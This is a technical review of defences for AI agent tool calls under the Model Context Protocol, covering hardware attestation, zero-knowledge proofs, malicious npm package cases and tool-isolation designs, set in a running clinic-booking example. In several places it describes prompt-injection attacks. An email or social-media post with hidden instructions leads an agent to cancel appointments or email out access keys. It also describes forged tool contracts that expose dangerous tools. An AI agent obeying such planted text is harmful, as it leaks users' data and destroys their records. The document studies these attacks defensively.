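*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after the server passes its check. A provider might go back to an old version with a known vulnerability, or forward requests through an undeclared proxy, while the clinic's access token continues to work. The design therefore requires a "lease" for risky calls. After a verifier appraises the server's software, a lease issuer signs a short-lived permission that names that software, the tool, the limits on its arguments and the caller's key. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease just before the tool runs.

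The lease contains the tool's name and details of its arguments, so an outside company that issued leases would learn about the oncology visit. But the verifier needs only the evidence about the server, so the gateway company could appraise the software and the clinic or the hospital group could issue the lease.

In tests of four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of misuse, the full design allowed every ordinary call and blocked every attack. Neither OAuth alone nor attestation at connection time blocked any of the attacks. These results support attestation less strongly than they seem to, because the attacks mostly involved things like calling the wrong tool or calling tools in the wrong order. A version that checked those details without any attestation blocked five of the six.

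Ding and colleagues isolated the value of attestation better in a separate experiment. They ran 190 attacks against the full design, then removed one part at a time. Without the check on the server's software, 30 attacks succeeded, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched software. Without the check on the age of the evidence, 20 succeeded. The experiment simulated the attestation, so it tested the design's logic but not the hardware.

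The results also depended on how long the gate would accept an old appraisal:

| Maximum age of the appraisal | Attacks blocked when the software changed after the check |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 100% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

The exact percentages depend on how quickly the simulated attacker acted, so 50 milliseconds isn't a universal threshold. But cMCP's default for its own evidence is 24 hours. That may be reasonable if changing the gateway's software means restarting the machine and losing the private key, because the clinic's connection would then fail. It would be far too long for a server where an operator can replace the booking program without losing the key.

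### Few measurements concern tool calls

The full ACLE-MCP design slowed normal calls modestly. The 95th-percentile delay, which 95% of normal calls stay under, rose from 12.20 milliseconds with OAuth alone to 15.34, an increase of 25.7%. Ding and colleagues had only 40 normal calls for each figure, and they used a simulated verifier with recent results already stored, so the figures don't include the time real hardware attestation takes. Attesting once per connection came out slower than the full design, at 17.30 milliseconds. Some of these differences are probably noise.

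Hardware protection for tool calls is still rare in the research. Of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compare in their 2026 survey, only Omega clearly provides it. They credit Omega and AttestMCP alone with directly protecting tool calls from tampering, and list AttestMCP as "TEE-backed". That label is doubtful, because AttestMCP's published design uses ordinary certificates and message authentication codes. They also treat hardware attestation of the tool server as something to add to AttestMCP, and say that nobody has standardised a way to do it.

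Omega runs the agents, the model and the policy checker in one confidential virtual machine, with a graphics processor that has its own protected memory. The agents run at a lower hardware privilege level than the checker, so if a malicious email takes over the clinic's agent, the agent still can't reach the checker's memory to switch off the rule against cancellations. The clinic could rent such a machine and inspect its own calls there, leaving the outside gateway company to check only the tool servers.

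Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performs as well as a system without confidential computing and that its rules prevented a range of attacks in MCPSecBench, a set of security tests for MCP. They found that a separate confidential machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start. Omega avoids most of this delay by running many agents in one machine and reusing measurements of the parts that haven't changed.

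Most of the other published figures are for running language models. Forough and colleagues cite a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 processors. Hazy Research measured less than 1% extra delay with a large model and long inputs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a system for private use of language models, spreads the main overhead of attestation over many requests, reducing it to a few milliseconds each. A model may take seconds to answer, so this overhead is hard to notice. A few milliseconds would be a larger share of a quick tool call, but probably still acceptable for booking appointments.

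### A correct measurement of the wrong rules

The evidence shows which rules the gateway loaded, not whether they are sensible. If the clinic's rules permit fifty cancellations an hour, the gateway will let all forty through and record them accurately. cMCP also has an "advisory" mode, which logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed, and a "silent" mode, which doesn't even log it. The clinic therefore has to check the measured configuration as well as the hash of the rules.

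A signed record also doesn't prove what happened afterwards. Sokolov's draft proposes tying an agent's records to hardware evidence, which shows what kind of system produced them. Sokolov points out that this doesn't independently confirm the actions they report. For example, a record that the gateway allowed the booking doesn't show that the hospital group's server made it.

Keeping the reference values up to date may be the hardest part for a small clinic. Every new release of the gateway changes its hash, and a firmware update may change it too. If the clinic's list is out of date, the clinic will refuse a good gateway or keep accepting an old version with a known security hole. Somebody has to publish the new values promptly and withdraw the old ones, and the clinic has to trust whoever does this.

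Restricting where a protected program can send data can reduce the burden, because the clinic then doesn't have to trust all of the program's code. *Sharing is caring* (2026) presents MICA, a research system that does this on Arm processors. MICA includes in the attested evidence the permitted connections between protected components, and between them and the outside. A flawed inspection program could still make bad decisions about the booking, but it would have fewer ways to leak the booking's details. The paper reports "modest overheads" for its prototype.

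The hardware is also open to attack. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully patched SEV-SNP and TDX systems, using physical access to the machines. Someone with such a key could sign false evidence that convinces the clinic an honest gateway is reading its calls.

Defenders of confidential computing reply that these systems are meant to stop remote attackers and dishonest administrators, not attackers with physical access to the machine. Siddique makes this argument and says that attestation reduces the number of parties one has to trust, but not to zero. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model.

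How far this helps the clinic depends on who owns the machine. If the gateway company rents it from a large cloud provider, the company's staff probably have no physical access to the hardware, and the clinic has to trust the provider's physical security instead. If the company owns the machine, the party the clinic is worried about has physical access to it. The SEAT draft calls for evidence tied to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives each machine, which could help the clinic tell these cases apart. Until something like that is available, a clinic using this approach should insist on a cloud provider it already trusts and get separate confirmation that the gateway runs there.

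## The case for cryptographic proofs about hidden calls

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the gateway's hardware, because the gateway would never hold the call in readable form. The clinic's host would send it the encrypted booking and a proof that the booking uses a tool on the approved list. The gateway company could check the proof without learning that the tool was `schedule_oncology_visit`.

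The mathematics is well established, and researchers have built something similar for website lookups. But no published system appears to implement the full construction for tool calls, so it remains possible only in principle.

### From a hash to a commitment

A plain hash of the tool's name wouldn't hide it for long. If the gateway company has collected 100,000 tool names from public registries and can calculate 10 million hashes a second, it can try them all in 0.01 seconds. A stronger hash function wouldn't help, because the weakness is the small number of possible names.

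The host can fix this by choosing a secret 256-bit random number *r* and sending *C* = *H*(name, *r*). The company now has to guess *r* as well as the name, and trying every combination would take about 10⁷⁵ seconds. *C* is a commitment, which hides the name and stops the host from later claiming a different one, because the host can't feasibly find another name and random number that give the same *C*. The host needs a new *r* for every call. Otherwise all oncology bookings would have the same commitment, and the company could count them.

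A commitment alone gives the gateway no reason to let the call through, since the host could have committed to `cancel_visit` or to nonsense.

### Proving that a hidden tool is on the list

Whoever approves the tools first arranges them in a hash tree. Each leaf is a hash of one tool's signed definition and its server's address. With four tools, the tree looks like this:

```text
              R = H(A, B)
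             /           \
     A = H(L1, L2)    B = H(L3, L4)
       /      \          /      \
      L1      L2        L3      L4

L1 = get_opening_hours    L2 = schedule_oncology_visit
L3 = schedule_flu_jab     L4 = send_reminder
```

The root *R* depends on every tool in the list, so the gateway needs to store only *R*. In an ordinary inclusion proof for the oncology tool, the host sends L2, L1 and B. The gateway computes *H*(*H*(L1, L2), B) and accepts if the result is *R*. A proof for a list of 100,000 tools needs only 17 neighbouring hashes, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. But the gateway receives L2, and anyone with the list can look up which tool it matches.

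In the zero-knowledge version, the host keeps those values to itself and proves that they would have passed the check:

- **Public:** the root *R*, a commitment *C*, and a new random number *n* from the gateway.
- **Secret:** the leaf *L*, its neighbouring hashes, and the random number *r*.
- **Proved:** the host knows a leaf, neighbours and *r* for which the hashes lead to *R* and *C* = *H*(*L*, *r*).

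*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) divides information in much the same way to verify an agent's permissions. The verifier sees a commitment to the requested action, the policy's identifier and a sign of freshness, while the agent's secret and private attributes stay hidden.

You can prove that you know a number without revealing it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example that uses only remainders after division by 23. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and everyone knows *y* = 2⁷ = 13 (because 128 leaves a remainder of 13).

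1. The prover picks a random *w* = 3 and sends *a* = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. The prover computes *w* + *ex* = 38 and sends *z* = 5, since the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here and 38 leaves a remainder of 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ = *a* × *y*ᵉ. Both sides come to 9.

A prover who didn't know *x* could prepare for one challenge but not for whichever one the verifier picked. The exchange reveals nothing about *x*, because anyone could fake a record of it by choosing *z* and *e* first and then computing a matching *a*. Real systems use much larger numbers and usually replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the public values, so that the proof takes a single message. If *n* is among those values, a proof made for one request fails for any other.

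For a hash tree, a developer writes the whole check as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. The prover then shows that it knows secret values satisfying all of them. The number of multiplications largely determines how long this takes.

### Tying the proof to the actual call

A compromised host could prove that `get_opening_hours` is on the list and then send an encrypted `cancel_visit`. The proof would be valid, and the hospital group's server would cancel the appointment. To prevent this, the proof has to show that the ciphertext passing through the gateway contains a call to the tool in the hidden leaf.

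*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for ordinary TLS 1.3 connections. A dishonest caller can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two keys. If the proof showed only that some key decrypts the ciphertext to an approved call, the host could use one key in the proof while the server used the other. The circuit therefore has to establish that the key comes from the connection's opening handshake, which the gateway saw.

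Proving the host's side of the handshake by repeating it inside the circuit took 94 seconds. Grubbs and colleagues cut this to 16.5 seconds by having the circuit check an authentication code in the server's handshake reply. The code depends on the shared secret, so checking it lets the circuit skip the slowest steps. The host does this proof once per connection. It then commits to the key, and later proofs only have to show that the host used the same key.

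*Binding Agent ID* (2025) also ties a proof to a recorded TLS session, but it makes the server's identity public. That would be enough for the clinic if the gateway already knew the server's address.

MCP's new headers might reduce the computation these proofs need. The tool's name now appears near the start of the request, and an up-to-date server rejects a call whose header and body don't match. A proof could therefore decrypt only the first few hundred bytes, as Grubbs and colleagues do when they check that a connection carries web traffic. But newer versions of HTTP compress their headers, so the circuit would also have to handle the compression.

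If tool servers cooperated, the clinic wouldn't need to prove anything about TLS. The gateway would check the membership proof and sign *C*. The host would put the signature, *C* and *r* inside the encrypted call, and the server would run the tool only if it matched the commitment. This requires an honest server and a change to its software, which Grubbs and colleagues set out to avoid.

### What related systems can do

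Grubbs and colleagues tested their design on DNS lookups, in which a computer asks for a website's network address. A school may have to block adult sites, but it doesn't need to know which permitted sites its pupils visit. In the test, the client proved that a hidden domain name was absent from a list of two million blocked domains by showing that the name fell between two neighbouring entries in a sorted hash tree.

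The tree accounted for only about a fifth of the circuit's 195,000 multiplications. A membership proof for 100,000 tools should need even fewer, roughly 4,500, for 17 tree levels and a commitment at about 250 multiplications per hash. Most of the computation goes to decrypting and reading the message.

A close precedent for an approved-tool list concerns resolvers, the servers that answer DNS lookups. A client sends its lookup through a proxy and proves to the local network that the hidden resolver is approved. The implementation supports a list with only one entry, so the network still knows which resolver the client is using. Its developers suggest a hash tree for longer lists.

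Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, made the blocked-domain check much faster with a different proof system and a smaller circuit. Gopalakrishna built a gateway that checks proofs attached to live MCP calls, though the proofs are about numbers. In the test case, an agent placing a share order proves that the order's value is below the client's limit without revealing the value. The gateway rejected calls with missing, altered or reused proofs.

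| System | What the proof hides | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grubbs and colleagues | A website name | 3.1 seconds, after the connection is set up | Under 5 milliseconds | 128 bytes |
| Zhang and colleagues | A website name | About 350 milliseconds | About 50 milliseconds | 30 KB |
| Gopalakrishna | A number | 6.2 milliseconds | 1.0 millisecond | 608 bytes |

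Gopalakrishna's speed is not a fair guide to how fast a proof that hides a tool's name would be, because Gopalakrishna's proof concerns a committed number and doesn't have to open a TLS connection. The gateway also sees which rule each proof is for, which reveals a lot about the kind of call. The design allows for set-membership proofs, which the clinic would need, but Gopalakrishna leaves measuring them for later.

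### Blind-signed tokens and anonymous groups

Privacy Pass, an older standard set out in RFCs 9576 to 9578, also lets someone prove approval without revealing an identity. A visitor gets a token from an issuer and later redeems it at a website. The website can then check that the visitor has passed some test, such as proving they are human, without being able to track them.

One version uses a blind RSA signature. The issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private key *d*, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*. Leaving out some formatting, it works like this:

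1. The visitor creates a random token, hashes it to a number *m*, and picks a secret random number *r*.
2. The visitor sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ, which looks random.
3. The issuer signs it by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*.
4. The visitor divides by *r* and keeps *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.

Even if the issuer and the website compare records, they can't match the token to the visit during which the issuer signed it, except through clues such as timing. For tool calls, an approval service could check the name `schedule_oncology_visit` and issue a token, which the host would give to the gateway. But the token wouldn't be tied to a ciphertext, so a compromised host could get one for `get_opening_hours` and use it for `cancel_visit`. Blind signing matters only if an outsider runs the approval service. If the clinic ran it, an ordinary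 signature on a random number would hide the tool equally well.

If every security chip used in remote attestation signed with its own permanent key, anyone who received its evidence could track the machine. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group included in its chip specifications, prevents this. An issuer checks the chip once and gives it a credential for its secret key. The chip can then sign evidence and prove in zero knowledge that it holds such a credential. The verifier needs only the issuer's public key and learns that some genuine chip signed the evidence.

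DAA also lets a verifier choose whether to recognise a returning chip. The chip combines its secret with a label when it signs, so a verifier can link two signatures from the same chip only if they use the same label. If someone publishes a chip's leaked secret, verifiers can test new signatures against it and reject any that match.

The group could in principle consist of approved tool servers. A server would sign the gateway's random number to prove that it was a member without revealing which one. This would add little privacy if the gateway relays the traffic, because the gateway already knows the server's address. The signature would also show only that the server was approved, not the tool, unless the issuer gave each tool its own credential.

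Nobody appears to have published a system that uses Privacy Pass or DAA to hide which tool an agent calls. The closest system is the private version of Zhou's agent certificates, which uses BBS+ signatures, as do some DAA schemes. The issuer signs the certificate's entries as a list of separate messages, so the agent can keep some of them hidden. This protects the agent's tool list but not the individual call.

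### Proofs about MCP messages in zk-MCP

Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to MCP messages. In their system, zk-MCP, two agents exchange messages as usual, and both can read them. After the session, an agent proves facts about the messages to an outside auditor, for purposes such as billing or compliance. The auditor can't block a call because the calls have already finished.

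The agent gives the auditor a hash of each message and a count of how many messages there were of each type. It then proves that it knows messages with those hashes and counts. For every message, the circuit does the following:

1. It checks that the message has the form `{"type": "X"}`.
2. It extracts the type and confirms that it matches exactly one of eight known types.
3. It adds one to the count for that type.
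4. It hashes the message and its length with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such circuits.

The circuit accepts messages of at most 64 bytes, with a type of at most 20 bytes. The clinic's booking takes 149 bytes even without spaces or metadata, and MCP's messages have a `method` field where the circuit looks for `type`, so this version of zk-MCP couldn't process the booking. Jing and Qi also plan to prove how much text a model processed and whether its output is authentic, but the circuit they describe covers only formats, counts and hashes.

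One of the two security properties is *data authenticity*, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must know messages that fit the public hashes and counts. It doesn't show that anyone sent those messages. An agent could invent eight messages and prove correct counts for them, unless the other agent confirmed the hashes.

*Communication privacy* means that an attacker who picks two messages and receives a proof about one of them can't tell which it was, beyond guessing. Jing and Qi argue that the system has this property because the proof reveals nothing extra and nobody can reverse the hashes. But the hashes contain no secret random number, so the attacker can hash both messages and see which hash matches the proof. The system therefore seems to fail its own definition. If a message consists only of its type, the auditor needs just eight guesses to identify it. Adding a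 secret random number to each hash would fix this.

Jing and Qi measured the performance of proofs covering 1 to 512 messages on machines with eight-core laptop processors. Proving time grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed roughly constant. They chose eight messages per proof and tried the system with three language models. They report an overhead below 4.14%, but the paper applies that figure to proof generation in one place, to verification in another and to the total in a third. Since the agents generate proofs after the session, even a slow proof wouldn't delay a tool call.

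zk-MCP doesn't establish who published a tool. A malicious server could exchange correctly formatted messages, and the audit would pass. To check provenance, the circuit would have to compare the called tool with an approved list, as in the hash-tree construction.

### Objections to relying on proofs

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs overkill for interactive agents because they can take minutes per query. That objection is about proving that a language model ran correctly, and running a model takes far more computation than finding a tool in a list. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, a proof about a hidden tool call might add less than a second, which a user already waiting for a model to respond might not mind.

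The gateway company would have more reason to object. A 16-core machine checking proofs in batches handled at most 380 DNS requests a second, each 255 bytes long. The clinic's full web request is more than twice that length. Zhang and colleagues can remove the delay for the user by letting traffic through and checking the proof afterwards, but the gateway would then detect a forbidden `cancel_visit` only after the server had run it.

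If an approved tool turns out to be malicious, the list's owner removes its leaf and publishes a new root. Old proofs then fail, so the tool is revoked quickly without revealing who was using it. But proofs for good tools also fail until each host has the new tree. If a gateway accepts yesterday's root to avoid this, the malicious tool stays usable for another day. Hosts should also download the whole tree, because requesting only one tool's neighbours would reveal the tool. The download is small, since the leaves for 1,000 tools take up only 32 KB.

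A proof hides a tool only among the other tools on the approved list. If there are four and the clinic uses them equally, the gateway company will guess correctly a quarter of the time. If three-quarters of the calls are oncology bookings, it can be right three-quarters of the time by always guessing "oncology". A long list shared by many clinics can help, but the server's address may still narrow the choice to the few tools on that server. The clinic should also check any list the gateway company writes, since the company could give that clinic a special list containing little besides the oncology tool.

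Some rules about a call's arguments take little computation to prove. Suppose the clinic allows bookings up to 90 days ahead, and the receptionist books on 7 October for 12 November, which is *v* = 36 days away. The host can commit to *v* with a Pedersen commitment, *C* = *vG* + *rH*, where *r* is a secret random number and *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve (this *H* isn't the hash function). The gateway can then compute 90*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to 90 − *v*, without learning *v*. The host proves that *v* and 90 − *v* are both at least zero. Gopalakrishna's gateway checks order limits this way.

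A membership proof could also show that 48213 is one of the clinic's patients. The gateway company would need only the root of a hash tree, not the patient list. In both cases the host would still have to prove that the hidden value is the one in the encrypted call.

Rules that search text take much more computation to prove. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of Microsoft's rules for detecting bank account, passport and social security numbers. A complete proof for a 2,000-byte message took 6.4 seconds and about 10 GB of memory to generate. Their system also treats each message separately, so it couldn't detect forty cancellations. The host could in principle keep a hidden running count and prove that it was below five, but none of these systems does this. Gopalakrishna adds that rules requiring judgment, such as whether a message is appropriate for a client, don't reduce neatly to arithmetic.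 A gateway in attested hardware could apply all of these rules with ordinary software, so a clinic willing to trust the hardware would need much less computation.

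## Does a verified source make a tool safe?

A gateway can confirm a tool's source in several ways, some of which hide `schedule_oncology_visit` from the gateway company. But checking only the source is enough only if tools from good sources behave well. The company has little reason to read the clinic's calls if these tools nearly always behave well, but if they often don't, someone has to run a program that examines what the tools do.

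### Trusted packages that turned malicious

The security firm Koi, which discovered the malicious postmark-mcp email package, found that the package's developer seemed trustworthy. He was a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Developers were already recommending the package to their teams when he added the line that copied emails. He added it in version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025. Koi's software flagged the change in the package's behaviour. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove it from machines that already had it.

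Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The estimate is mostly guesswork, because it assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 total downloads, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's figure of 1,500 a week.

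Requiring Postmark's own signature would have kept the package out, but anyone who already trusted the engineer would have accepted version 1.0.16, because he published that version too.

In more recent cases, attackers have put malicious code into the genuine package. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, in about six minutes. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that one of these packages has over 12.7 million downloads a week. The attackers ran their code inside TanStack's own release process and published with that process's identity. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack said nobody had stolen its npm tokens.

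The malicious versions therefore had valid build provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that a package came from. Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, notes that the records met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades protection against tampering during a build. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a later case, in August, in which ten malicious versions of another package all had valid provenance.

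In September an attacker did the same to an MCP server package, dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the findings of the security firm CloudSEK. Someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and changed the release process so that it would publish without supervision. The resulting version gave the attacker remote control of a machine once the MCP server started. It was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. But the package would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK points out that provenance shows where a package was built, but not whether its source is trustworthy.

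All of these packages run on the user's own machine. The clinic would have even less warning with a remote server, because the hospital group could install a compromised package without the clinic knowing.

### A signed tool that leaks to a permitted address

A user who expects some signed tools to be malicious can limit which files the tools may open and which internet addresses they may contact. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) shows how a signed tool can get around such limits.

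The attacker in this threat model controls everything in a release, including its code, dependencies and later updates. The release has a valid signature from the key the host expects, and the tool does its advertised job. This model covers both a publisher who turns malicious and a hijacked release process like TanStack's.

Suppose the clinic installs a signed document tool on its own machine. The tool can summarise documents locally and send scans to an outside text-recognition service, which the clinic allows to receive invoices but not medical letters. On Monday the agent asks the tool to summarise patient 48213's oncology letter. On Tuesday it asks for the text of a scanned invoice, and hidden code in the tool adds Monday's letter to the request sent to the service. The tool's signature is valid, the service's address is permitted, and the call seems to involve only an invoice. The tool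 could also leak the letter in a single call if the agent gave it both documents but meant only the invoice to go to the service.

This is useful to an attacker who controls the permitted service. It also works if the permitted destination is public, such as a blog.

Aun and colleagues tested a tool of this kind against MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta released in May 2026. MCPGuard-Dynamic applies rules about files, programs and destinations, and its strongest settings enforce them in the core of the operating system. At those settings, it blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address. But the tool that saved documents from earlier calls leaked them through the permitted service in all three trials under each of seven configurations. Three trials is a small number, but the result follows from the design, because MCPGuard-Dynamic controls where a program may connect but not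 which documents it sends. Aun and colleagues describe this as a limit of the approach rather than a bug.

The researchers also had a language model write more malicious versions of a signed note-reading tool, and 91 of them worked. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The list's overall success rate of 78% depends on how many of each kind the researchers happened to generate, so it doesn't predict how well the list would work against real attacks. They say their collection doesn't show how common such code is.

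Checking the tools before use didn't solve the problem either. The researchers wrote 52 malicious releases by hand. After they disguised the code, an automated scan flagged only one release. A trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed some tools whose hidden code was dormant or waited for a particular trigger.

### Running each call in disposable copies

Aun and colleagues' remedy, germline execution, assumes that the tool may be malicious and limits the data it can see. If the agent gives the clinic's document tool both an invoice and patient 48213's letter, it works like this:

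1. When the clinic installs the tool, the host verifies the signature and starts a clean process, the germline, which loads the tool's code but never receives any user data.
2. Before the call, a trusted program called the broker reads the labels that the clinic has put on its documents. It works out that the text-recognition service may see the invoice and that the agent may see both documents.
3. The broker makes a copy of the clean process and gives it only the invoice. It delivers this copy's request to the service.
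4. It makes another copy with both documents. This copy returns the result to the agent, but the broker never delivers its requests to the service.
5. The broker destroys each copy when it has finished.

Hidden code can't send the letter to the service because no single copy of the tool has both the letter and access to the service. Tuesday's attack also fails because Monday's copy no longer exists. A legitimate tool that needs to keep data between calls can store it with the broker, which gives it only to later copies that are allowed to see it.

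The researchers prove that the requests *Q* reaching a destination *d* depend on only five things:

*Q*(*d*) = *F*(*m*, *X*(*d*), *S*(*d*), *t*, *R*(*d*))

Here *F* is the tool's program, *m* is the public information about the call, *X*(*d*) is the set of documents that *d* may see, and *S*(*d*) is the stored data available to the copy that serves *d*. *t* is the fixed clock and random seed that the broker supplies, and *R*(*d*) is the set of replies that the copy may receive. Patient 48213's letter isn't in *X*(*d*) when *d* is the text-recognition service, so the letter's contents can't affect what the service receives. The proof assumes that the copies are isolated, the labels are right, and nobody sends information through the timing of requests.

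The main test had 51 attack cases, each run three times. The researchers put a random marker in every protected document and searched for it in everything that reached five test destinations.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
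| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Disposable copies that each hold all of a call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent itself passed on protected data, so the tool was responsible for the other 108. The result of zero leaks covers only attacks that the researchers wrote and markers that their software could recognise, although the software checked for several common encodings. The proof is better evidence because it doesn't depend on recognising a leak.

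A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. When the researchers ran four ordinary MCP servers this way, the median delay per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Whole tasks hardly slowed, because the language model took most of the time. The median task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds with the other defences.

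However, the design treats the tool's name and arguments as public and includes them in *m*, which every copy receives. If the agent passed patient number 48213 as an ordinary argument, the document tool could send it to the text-recognition service without breaking the guarantee. To protect the number, the clinic would have to pass it as a labelled item, and the tool's name would still be public. Germline execution therefore protects documents from a malicious tool but doesn't hide the call. It is still compatible with a blind gateway, because the broker runs next to the tool on the clinic's own machine.

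The clinic couldn't use most of the design on the hospital group's booking server, because it can't copy a process running on another organization's machine. For remote tools, the broker must treat every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the server was ever allowed to receive. In one test, this blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. The design also deals only with leaks. A malicious tool can delete an appointment without sending any secret data, so the clinic would need a separate control on actions.

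### What signatures add to checks on behaviour

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) directly compares signatures with checks on what tools do. It starts from a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model unless the task requires them. The gate reads a contract for each tool, which lists the conditions the tool needs, its effects, its risk level and the authorization it requires.

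Suppose the receptionist asks for a booking. The gate searches for the most efficient sequence of tools that ends in a booked visit and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence. Since `cancel_visit` doesn't help book a visit, the model can't call it, even if a malicious email contains an instruction to do so.

An attacker can defeat the gate by changing the contract of `cancel_visit` so that the tool appears to produce a booked visit in one step. The gate then picks it as the shortest route. When Iyer and Babu changed the contracts of eight high-risk tools, the gate exposed the tool every time if its conditions and effects were both false. It did so only 25% of the time if just the risk label was false, because most of the mislabelled tools were still irrelevant to the task.

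Their defence, ContractGuard, has three layers:

- **Signed provenance** replaces any contract from an untrusted signer with a trusted reference copy, and drops tools that have no reference copy.
- **Typed contracts** compare the important fields of a contract from a trusted signer with the reference copy and restore any that differ.
- **Effect checks** compare the tool's output with its declared effects and keep undeclared effects out of the record that the gate uses for later decisions.

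The attack success rates show what each layer contributed:

| Attack | No defence | Signed provenance | Typed contracts added | Effect checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False contract signed by the attacker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Excessive permissions in a contract from a trusted signer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accurate-looking contract, but undeclared effects when the tool runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

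Signed provenance stopped only the attack in which the signer was wrong. Iyer and Babu then let an attacker choose among 256 combinations of changes for each tool. The attacker could beat one or two layers but not all three. An early version of this search exposed a gap, since the second layer checked only the authorizations a tool could grant, not the ones it required. The researchers fixed this by comparing all the important fields.

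They also ran the first and third attacks in the table on six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B. Without a defence, the first attack succeeded 100% of the time and the third 88% of the time on every model. With all three layers, neither attack ever succeeded.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the benchmark represents a tool's effects as entries in a list, and the defence restores contracts from a reference copy that the attacker isn't allowed to change, so a false field can't survive. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that ContractGuard offers no protection if someone compromises the reference copy. The effect check also runs after the tool has acted, so it can stop a false effect from unlocking further tools but can't restore a cancelled appointment or recall an email.

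An outside gateway could apply the first two layers without reading any calls, because those layers need only the contracts. The effect check needs the tool's output, so the clinic's host or the hospital group would have to run it to keep the call private.

### Genuine tools called for a bad reason

Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that work even when no server is malicious and no software has been altered. In their example, a user asks an agent for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains hidden instructions for AI assistants. The agent reads the post, uses a file tool to open a settings file that contains access keys, and uses an email tool to send the file to the attacker.

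Every credential in this attack passes verification. The social media, file and email tools all come from genuine publishers, their definitions haven't changed, and their code does what it should. A proof that a hidden tool is on the approved list would also be valid. The clinic's forty cancellations are the same kind of failure.

Zhao and colleagues blame two features of MCP. Text that a tool retrieves can influence the agent's next action as if it were an instruction, and the protocol doesn't limit an agent to the tools its task requires. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and judged that 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%), could play a part in such an attack. An honest tool for reading web pages or sending email can be useful to an attacker because of what it does, so these servers aren't necessarily malicious, and stricter checks on publishers would barely change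 the numbers.

The defences that help here restrict what the agent can do. They include rules about a call's arguments, a gate that hides unnecessary tools, and the permission table in Maloyan's later version of AttestMCP. The clinic's own host can apply them all if the attacker has manipulated the model but not taken over the host program.

### What provenance does stop

Without provenance checks, an attacker can publish a package under a familiar name, or edit a tool definition on a server they have broken into. Neither attack requires hijacking a release process or manipulating an agent, and signatures stop both if the clinic knows which key to expect.

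Build provenance can also catch some malicious releases from stolen accounts. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes malicious versions of a plugin for an AI agent's memory. The account that published them had also published legitimate versions, so a check on the account would have passed. But the malicious versions hadn't come through the project's normal build process and lacked the usual reference to a source-code commit. A host that accepted only packages from that process would have refused them.

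These cases show how far each check goes:

| Case | Check for the expected publisher | Check for the project's normal build process |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Refuses it if the user expects Postmark | Refuses it if the user expects Postmark's project |
| MemTensor's npm plugin | Accepts it | Refuses it |
| TanStack | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| dforge-mcp | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Manipulated agent using genuine tools | Accepts them | Accepts them |

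Build provenance makes attacks harder. An attacker who might otherwise have needed only a stolen publishing password has to take over the source code or the release process. The TanStack and dforge-mcp cases show that attackers can still do this.

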